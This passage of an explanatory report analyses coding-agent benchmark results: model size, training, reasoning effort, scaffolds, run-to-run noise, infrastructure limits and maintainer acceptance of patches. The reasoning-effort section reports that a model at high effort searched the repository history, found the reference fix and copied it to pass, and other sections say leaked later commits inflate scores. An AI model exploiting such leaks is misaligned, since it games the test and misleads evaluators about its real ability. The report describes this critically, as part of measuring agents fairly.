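|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no agent training | 1.0% | 6.2% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3, no agent training | 7.6% | 23.2% | 15.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 10.6% | 20.6% | 10.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM | 15.2% | 40.2% | 25.0 |
| SWE-Mirror | 22.8% | 52.2% | 29.4 |
| SWE-Dev | 23.4% | 36.6% | 13.2 |
| SWE-Lego | 42.2% | 52.6% | 10.4 |

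In each pair, the larger model has the higher resolve rate. SWE-Gym's 14-billion-parameter version falls between its small and large models, at 16.4%. But differences in training can outweigh size, as the small SWE-Lego model has a higher resolve rate than the large models from SWE-Gym, SWE-Dev and SWE-agent-LM.

Parameter counts are also hard to compare between designs, because a dense model uses all its parameters for every token and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) applies the same training procedure to both kinds. The dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model resolved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while the mixture-of-experts model GLM-4.5-Air resolved 35.2%, although it has more parameters in total.

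### The same size with different training

Tao and colleagues list scores from 6.2% to 60.4% for models with 32 billion parameters. For the top score, the agent made 16 attempts at each task, and a second model chose which patch to submit. The containers also still held the later commits that include the fix. With one attempt and no later commits, the same model resolved 52.6% of the tasks.

Part of the rise from 6.2% to 52.6% comes from a better starting model, since Qwen3 resolves 23.2% without agent training. Tao and colleagues attribute another 25.6 points to their training data and 3.8 points to how they used it.

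They built the data by having a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, attempt about 32,000 tasks. They kept 14,100 trajectories that passed all the tests and another 4,000 that found the right files but not a complete fix. They then trained the smaller model to imitate the recorded actions. They gained the 3.8 points by excluding steps that had produced an error from the training signal and by starting with short trajectories before adding longer ones.

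Early in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's most common failure was failing to reproduce the bug (39% of failures). That problem soon disappeared, and running out of steps became the most common failure (35%). By the end, the model mostly failed by editing the wrong place or writing an incorrect fix. Much of the early gain therefore came from learning how to work as an agent.

The small SWE-Lego model scored 42.2%, the highest single-attempt result at its size in the comparison. Its training depended on a model 60 times larger, but it ran on the benchmark without that model. Its score is still above 41%, the highest that *Co-PatcheR* reports for 2025 among methods using a 70-billion-parameter model.

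Imitating a stronger model can also lower a small model's resolve rate. For BuggyMLE, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair machine-learning projects, then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. After imitating larger models, it made fewer malformed tool calls, but its resolve rate fell from 24.3% to 18.3%. The rate reached 33.0% after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful repairs on increasingly difficult tasks. After reinforcement learning on easy tasks alone, it was 17.0%.

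*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2026) reports that 24 of 39 representative models released between February 2025 and May 2026 were trained with reinforcement learning. But training a newer model to imitate another can still help. *MindForge* reports that Qwen3.6-27B gained 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14.2 on DeepSWE after training on GLM-5.2's attempts to rebuild whole programs.

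### Commercial models by product tier

Anthropic's more expensive tiers of Claude models score higher on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Of the three tiers compared here, Haiku is the cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is the most expensive. The tiers probably differ in size, but they may also differ in training.

| Model | Scaffold | Effort setting | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
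| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | high | 87.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | xhigh | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | xhigh | 99.4% | 98.0% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are the only fair comparison of model size, because they share a generation number, scaffold and effort setting. Haiku 5.5 scored 35 points lower than Sonnet 5 on the Hard split, but size alone can't explain the gap, because Haiku 5.5 is from a newer generation and ran in a simpler scaffold at a lower effort setting.

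Results across OpenAI's tiers are less consistent, even with the same scaffold and effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.5% on the full set, ahead of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra at 92.4%. On the Hard split, Terra resolves 44 tasks and Sol 42, though that reversal could easily be due to chance.

BuggyMLE compares all three models in a newer Claude generation, 5.5. Wu and colleagues ran them in the same sandbox with the same prompt. The table shows how many of the 22 projects each model fully repaired.

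| Bugs planted per project | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 23 to 60 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The models mostly rank in the expected order, but the differences are small. With ten bugs per project, Sonnet fixed every bug more often than Opus did, although Opus restored more of the lost test performance (92.2% against 86.4%). Their ranking in that condition therefore depends on whether the score requires every bug to be fixed.

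Model generation made a larger difference than model tier. With one bug per project, Haiku 4.5 repaired two of the 22 projects, while Haiku 5.5, released about a year later, repaired 17. Haiku 5.5 also beat the older Sonnet 5, which repaired 14. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, however, Sonnet 5 is ahead of Haiku 5.5. The two evaluations use different tasks, scaffolds and effort settings, and the scaffold or effort setting could account for some of the reversal.

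### Reasoning effort

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before each action. It changes the amount of computation without changing the model's parameters. Higher effort can also make an agent take more steps and check its work more often. Effort labels aren't comparable between companies, because each trains its models to respond to the setting in its own way.

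*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with one run per task at each effort setting. The tests used both the original containers, which expose the later commits, and a sealed version modelled on Cursor's. The table compares each model's lowest and highest effort settings, excluding runs with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Original containers, tasks resolved | Sealed containers, tasks resolved |
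|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

Sealing the containers reduces the apparent gain from higher reasoning effort for all eight models, from an average of 11.4 tasks to 3.6.

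The trajectories suggest why. In the original containers, Sol read the commit containing the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting. On one Open Library task, Sol fixed the bug in 15 calls with reasoning off. At the highest setting, it did the same work, then searched the repository's history, found the reference fix and copied it over its own file. Both runs passed, but the second cost about five times as much.

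With extra effort, Sonnet 5's score fell by three tasks and GLM-5.2's by five, but the sealed results are too noisy to show that the effort caused the drops. Runs that cost more than $5 also count as failed, even if the patch passes, which could penalise expensive models at high effort.

Reasoning effort helped much more on DeepSWE, whose newly written tasks have no earlier fix to find. Sun and colleagues analysed the DeepSWE team's published runs, which all used the mini-swe-agent scaffold. They estimated how often an agent would succeed if it got a second attempt whenever the first one failed.

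| Model | Low effort | Cost per task | Xhigh effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | $0.03 | 70.6% | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | $0.61 | 72.0% | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | $1.69 | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Sol leads Luna by 57 points at low effort but by only nine at xhigh, and Luna at xhigh beats Sol at low effort for about a quarter of the cost. The measured gap between two tiers therefore depends heavily on the effort setting. The absolute scores are probably too high, given how many passing DeepSWE patches TestJack rejected, but weak tests are unlikely to explain a rise from 2.8% to 70.6%.

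More reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score. In the sealed containers, Inkling resolved 19 of the 44 tasks with reasoning switched off and only 11 at low effort. Agents that can't reason at length often take more steps, which may compensate. The effect of effort also depends on feedback. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests models on a related task, finding security flaws by predicting the inputs that trigger them. With feedback, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose steadily from 25.0% at low effort to 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it passed four of 60 trials at low effort, two at medium and 11 at high.

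### Why six points can mean more than ten

Percentage points are a poor measure of improvement near 0% or 100%. A model that already resolves 95% of tasks can gain at most five points, however much better it becomes. Researchers often use log-odds instead. For a resolve rate p between 0 and 1, the log-odds are

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of successes per failure. A rate of 50% means one success per failure, so its log-odds are zero. The table compares a rise from 50% to 60% with the step from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

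| Change in resolve rate | Points gained | Successes per failure | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1 → 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 93.2% to 99.4% | 6.2 | 13.6 → 159.5 | 2.46 |

The second gain is smaller than the first in percentage points but six times larger in log-odds. It also removes a larger share of the failures, cutting them from 44 to four, while the first removes a fifth. Four failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between the two models' 95% confidence intervals is still 1.2 in log-odds, about three times the first change.

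The scale follows from a simple model of ability. Suppose each task has a difficulty d and the agent has an ability θ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

Raising θ by one unit then adds one to the log-odds of success on every task. This raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, a 95% chance to 98%, and a 1% chance to just under 3%. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so the log-odds of its overall score follow this pattern only roughly.

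Log-odds also change the comparison of small and large models. The larger model scores 15.6 points higher than the smaller one for untrained Qwen3, 25.0 for SWE-agent-LM and 29.4 for SWE-Mirror, but the difference in log-odds is about 1.3 for all three. The size effect looks smaller in points for untrained Qwen3 mainly because its scores are close to zero. SWE-Gym and SWE-Lego both gain about ten points with the larger model, but their log-odds gains are 0.78 and 0.42. SWE-Lego's training seems to have narrowed the gap between small and large models.

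Very low or very high scores can hide differences. In Wu and colleagues' data, the average solve rate of leading models ranges from 71% on SWE-bench Verified to 0% on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs from scratch. They found that differences in ability show mainly on benchmarks between these extremes. Researchers sometimes include an older model for this reason. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), which measures how much different hints help an agent, uses GPT-4o alongside GPT-5 partly because GPT-4o's lower starting score makes the effects easier to see. Very helpful task descriptions can also push scores too high to show differences, as they did for Sol and Luna in SWE-sweep.

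### How leaks and faulty tests bend the curve

Leaks can exaggerate the benefit of a larger model. When Tao and colleagues left the later commits in the containers, their small model gained 2.2 points and their large one 5.0, which widened the gap between them from 10.4 points to 13.2. The increase is modest and could be partly due to chance. The gaps between the older pairs in the first table may also be exaggerated, because teams that ran their models before September 2025 probably used containers with the same leak.

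The same can happen between generations, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 in Cursor's study. But a leak doesn't always favour the more capable model. At the highest effort setting in Sun and colleagues' original containers, Luna resolved 37 of the 44 tasks, ahead of the more expensive Sol (34) and Terra (32). In the sealed containers, Luna resolved 25, Sol 26 and Terra 27, differences too small to rank the three.

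Tests that reject correct patches affect the strongest models' scores most, because those models have few other failures. Suppose the tests for 2% of a benchmark's tasks reject every patch. Two agents that would otherwise score 93.2% and 99.4% then score 91.3% and 97.4%. The gap in points hardly changes, but the gap in log-odds falls by half, from about 2.5 to 1.3, so a few bad tasks can make a real improvement near 100% look much smaller on that scale.

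Tests that accept wrong patches can instead widen the gap in log-odds between two agents, if they miss a larger share of the stronger agent's wrong patches. For example, if they miss half of the weaker agent's wrong patches and three-quarters of the stronger one's, the gap grows by about 0.7. If they miss half of both agents' wrong patches, each agent's failures halve and the gap stays about the same. Sonnet 5's 44 failures and Opus 5's four include only the mistakes that the hidden tests caught.

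## How much the scaffold and chance contribute

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in mini-swe-agent, a much simpler scaffold. Part of the gap between their scores could come from the scaffolds or from luck rather than from the models.

### What a scaffold does

A language model only produces text. The scaffold sends it the task, runs the commands in its reply, adds their output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next step.

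The scaffold mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, which runs shell commands. It never shortens the conversation, so a long run ends when the conversation exceeds the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they condense older steps when the conversation gets too long. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step take up 800 tokens in mini-swe-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

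Agentless leaves the model less freedom. The model follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a patch and checking it, and does not choose its next step.

### Extra attempts

Some systems write several patches for each task and submit one. Extra attempts can raise a score even if the tools and prompts stay the same, so researchers use different measures for them:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt resolves a task, averaged over the tasks. An ordinary resolve rate estimates it from one run.
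- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.
- A best-of-k score is the resolve rate of a system that makes k attempts and picks one patch to submit, without seeing the hidden tests.

To estimate the middle two, researchers run the agent m times and count its successes c on each task. They then average these values over the tasks:

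$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The brackets count the ways to choose k runs. If an agent resolves a task in three of ten runs, its pass@1 on that task is 30%, its pass@5 is 92% and its pass^5 is zero.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE-preview repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified with the R2E-Gym scaffold. It resolved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The 52.9% is an upper limit on what a user could get from five attempts, because the user still has to find out which patch works.

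A best-of-k system needs a way to choose among its candidate patches. In a method from Scale Labs, a strong model explores the repository and writes a weighted list of criteria for a good fix. A second model then ranks 16 candidate patches by scoring each against the list. Such selection usually captures only part of the gain that perfect selection would give. For the larger SWE-Lego model, picking the best of 16 patches added only 2.8 points to the single-attempt score in the same containers.

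### One model in several scaffolds

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models in different scaffolds. The table shows the lowest and highest score for six of the models. "Developer's own" means a scaffold that the model's developer has not published.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range in points |
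|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-swe-agent) | 63.7% (developer's own) | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-swe-agent) | 72.7% (developer's own) | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-swe-agent) | 80.9% (developer's own) | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% (mini-swe-agent) | 76.2% (developer's own) | 2.0 |

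These ranges overstate the effect of the scaffold, because other things changed too. The 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and most of the other entries for that model apparently use an updated version from October. Without the June entry, the range shrinks from 20.0 points to 4.6. Reasoning effort also differs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-swe-agent with extended reasoning and 74.4% at medium effort. That 2.4-point difference is more than half of the model's range in the table.

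Guo and colleagues attribute the two-to-four-point lead of the developers' own scaffolds to choices such as prompts, patch selection and extra computation. That is plausible, but patch selection and extra computation could mean more attempts per task, and the published scores do not separate the effect of extra attempts from that of better tools.

The ranges are narrower for newer models. Strong models may depend less on the scaffold, but the newer rows also cover fewer scaffolds, and scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ.

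### Splitting ability between model and scaffold

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the two contributions from 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, each with a result for all 500 tasks. The method extends the ability model from the section on model size by splitting an agent's ability into three parts:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pairing}} - d_{\text{task}}$$

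Here p is the agent's chance of resolving the task. Each model and each scaffold has a number that raises or lowers the log-odds of success in every run that uses it, and a hard task lowers them for every agent. The pairing term covers the remaining variation, such as the effect of a scaffold that suits one model unusually well. It also includes luck and unrecorded differences between runs, such as a newer scaffold version.

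Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. If a company runs its own scaffold once with one model, the data can't separate the scaffold's effect on the score from the model's, and the split then depends largely on the statistical assumptions.

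Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which each model was used with at least two scaffolds and each scaffold was used with at least two models. The command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 provided a second test with many more such overlaps.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 with a single disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
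| SWE-bench Verified, 35 with overlaps | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The 35 runs include only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pairing. The scaffold's interval still includes the 38% from the full set. Terminal-Bench gives a narrower interval for the scaffold, 4% to 14%, but its tasks are not bug fixes.

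The shares also depend on which models are compared. Between the full set and the 35 runs, the variance due to scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the variance due to models tripled from 1.66 to 5.11. If the models in the smaller set had differed only as much as those in the full set, the scaffold's share would have been about 30%. The runs span almost three years, and including weak old models makes any scaffold effect look small by comparison. The scaffold's share would be larger among this year's best models.

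The 14% share also understates the scaffold's effect, because variance is based on squared differences. In the 35 runs, a scaffold one standard deviation above average raises a 50% chance of resolving a task to about 72%.

However, knowing the scaffold helped little in predicting a score. Bulut predicted 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. The predictions missed by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when averaging the same model's other scores.

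### The comparison on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues avoided the gaps in leaderboard data with a designed experiment, running three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The scaffolds Pi and OpenCode both have separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
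| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Dan and colleagues report that the task explains 31.7% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the pairing 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is variation from task to task and run to run. The scaffold's 0.29% is not directly comparable with Bulut's 14%. Bulut's figure is a share of the differences in ability between agents, while the 0.29% is a share of all the variation in whether a given agent resolved a given task, most of which would exist even if every agent were equally good.

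Removing the task and the remainder makes the figures comparable. The other three shares add up to 3.30%, of which the model accounts for 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing for 11%. In Bulut's 35 runs, the corresponding shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. In both analyses, the model accounts for about four-fifths of the differences between agents, though the match is partly luck because the V2 experiment covers only three models and measures pass or fail instead of log-odds.

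Chance accounts for only part of the 65.0%. Each combination attempted each task once, so the experiment cannot distinguish a lucky run from a model's consistent strength on a particular kind of task.

### Swapping the scaffold and running it again

Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between runs that used the same settings. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, without internet access, and repeated many of the runs without changing the settings. They then counted the tasks whose results differed between two runs.

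On 45 tasks that reviewers expected to take a human more than an hour, the median rerun changed 13% of the results. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out in the total score.

If a scaffold were good at particular tasks, it should win the same ones in a second round of runs. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at hard tasks on which two scaffolds produced different results in both rounds. The same scaffold won both times on five of 12 tasks, about as expected from coin flips. When they compared the two models in the same scaffold, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

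No scaffold was consistently ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-swe-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, the difference between Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, averaged across four models, was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of about one point either way.

Costs differed more between scaffolds than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, but each resolved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Kimi K3, which used half as many tokens per resolved task in Pi as in mini-swe-agent.

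### Pairings that fit badly

A few combinations of model and scaffold do have large effects. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a cap on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a higher cap, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. This supports the explanation, but the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.076).

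OpenCode also did best with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-swe-agent. This was the largest of many differences that Liu and Han measured, so the true difference is probably smaller. On the other 445 tasks, the two scaffolds were less than two points apart.

Bulut's data contain a similar reversal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result among the overlapping runs, 53%, with an agent from the company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% with Agentless and AutoCodeRover.

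The largest gap is in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. Devstral-2, a model trained for agentic coding, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% over ten runs in R2E-Gym. Chance can't explain a gap of almost 29 points. Training may explain it, since Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points when run in another.

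A scaffold can also appear weak because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a comparison called *Claw-SWE-bench*, in which the scores of five scaffolds using the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count how often an agent finishes normally and submits something the grader can use, to distinguish such failures from wrong fixes. They tested four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark. An agent can therefore fail many tasks because its scaffold is a bad match for the model or benchmark, while the choice among well-matched scaffolds usually changes the score by only a few points.

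### The margin of error on a score

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and another set of equally hard tasks would give a somewhat different score. For a resolve rate p on N tasks, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a resolve rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. On 51 tasks, the size of the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the standard error at the same rate is 5.6 points and the interval is about ±11 points.

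This formula treats the tasks as a random sample of bugs. Real benchmarks take their tasks from a few chosen projects, so the interval gives little information about how the agent would do on very different software.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference is usually smaller when both agents attempt the same tasks, because both pass the easy tasks and fail the hardest ones, so an unusually easy set raises both scores. The difference then depends only on the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails.

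A paired test uses only the tasks on which the two scaffolds gave different results. In the V2 experiment, Kimi K3 resolved six tasks only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode, and the other 619 had the same result in both. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of the 23 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 17 would occur about 3% of the time. The paired 95% interval for OpenCode's lead is 0.3 to 3.2 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives an interval from about −0.2 to 3.6, which includes zero.

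However, runs that disagree on only a few tasks provide little evidence about which scaffold is better. Two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks typically disagree on about six. Even if one scaffold solved all six and so led by 13 points, the result would be only barely significant. With 445 tasks, a comparison could detect a difference of about five points four times out of five.

A significant difference between one pair of runs may also disappear when the runs are repeated and the results pooled. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first round. In the second, OpenCode led mini-swe-agent by 3.4 points, which was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both rounds, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

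### How much a score changes on a rerun

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies that two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.7 points on average.

Some of these runs used a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most probable next token. Even these runs can differ, because small rounding differences in the computation can change a token, and everything after it may change too. In one pair of runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The other searched the whole directory and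 resolved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and it could lower the score. In the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, a larger change than most scaffold swaps produce.

The instability is concentrated in some tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on 32 test cases, GLM-5.1 passed 15 cases in all five runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on the other 16. The total score can stay steady even when the results on many individual tasks change. When *SWE-agent* (2024) tested GPT-4 six times on SWE-bench Lite, every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent resolved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across the six runs.

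Repeating the runs and averaging the scores reduces this noise. If single runs have a standard deviation σ, the number of runs n that each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues report the same numbers, based on models that resolve at most about 64% of the benchmark. An agent that resolves nearly every task has fewer tasks that it resolves in some runs but not others, so its score should vary less. More runs do not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

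### Memory and time limits

The computers that run the evaluation can shift every task's result in the same direction, so standard confidence intervals do not account for this effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail when the benchmark's recommended resources were a strict maximum, and 0.5% when there was no limit. The score was six points higher without a limit.

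Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large libraries or running memory-intensive test suites. A strict limit therefore favours agents that write efficient code.

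The effect on bug fixing was smaller. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends doubting leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but has not measured this.

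Time limits can matter in the same way. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced one agent's leaderboard score with a footnote because OpenBlock Labs, the agent's maker, had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit.

A longer limit does not always help, because failed attempts tend to be long. In the V2 experiment, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. In one setup in *SWE-Effi* (2025), failed attempts used more than four times the resources of successful ones. When Qwen3.8-27B ran in OpenCode on Liu and Han's hard tasks, nine of its 45 attempts reached the 96-minute limit. With a ten-hour limit, none did, but the number of tasks passed changed by only one.

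Evaluators often change several of these conditions at once. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the models' scores rose significantly. Epoch reran the most important models and removed the older results from its default graph, because otherwise gains from the new setup would have looked like improvements in the newer models.

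## What a resolve rate says about software work

Even with fair tests, no leaks and enough repeated runs to average out luck, a benchmark's resolve rate would measure only how often an agent's patch makes a program behave as the tests require. Before accepting a patch, maintainers usually also want the code to follow the project's conventions, come with its own tests and documentation, and be easy for the next programmer to change.

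### Working code that wasn't finished

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared these two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and withheld the developers' tests.

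The agent passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and concluded that all 15 patches needed more work before the project could merge them.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
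| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The four passing patches had nearly as many problems outside the core behaviour as the failing ones, though four patches are too few for exact percentages. METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. The reviewers made this estimate by comparing each patch with the developer's version. A programmer without that version would also have to find out what was wrong.

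Both projects are strict, and a small in-house program might have accepted some of the same patches. The scaffold was basic and the model is now old.

### What maintainers accept

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited people who make such decisions. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests, one of the most common faults in the earlier study.

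METR also mixed in 47 reference patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the resolve rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If R is the average resolve rate and M the unadjusted acceptance rate, both in percent, then

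$$R - M = 34.9, \qquad R - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

The resolve rate works out to about 58% and the acceptance rate to about 23%, so the maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human patches.

The size of the adjusted gap depends heavily on the 68%, but METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in that figure. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches from their own projects, which would make the human figure too high and exaggerate the gap.

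Some patches were rejected because they did not fix the issue or broke other code. The hidden tests had wrongly accepted these patches, like those that SWE-ABS caught with stronger tests. Others were rejected only for poor code quality, which no test of behaviour would catch. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches in the study (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

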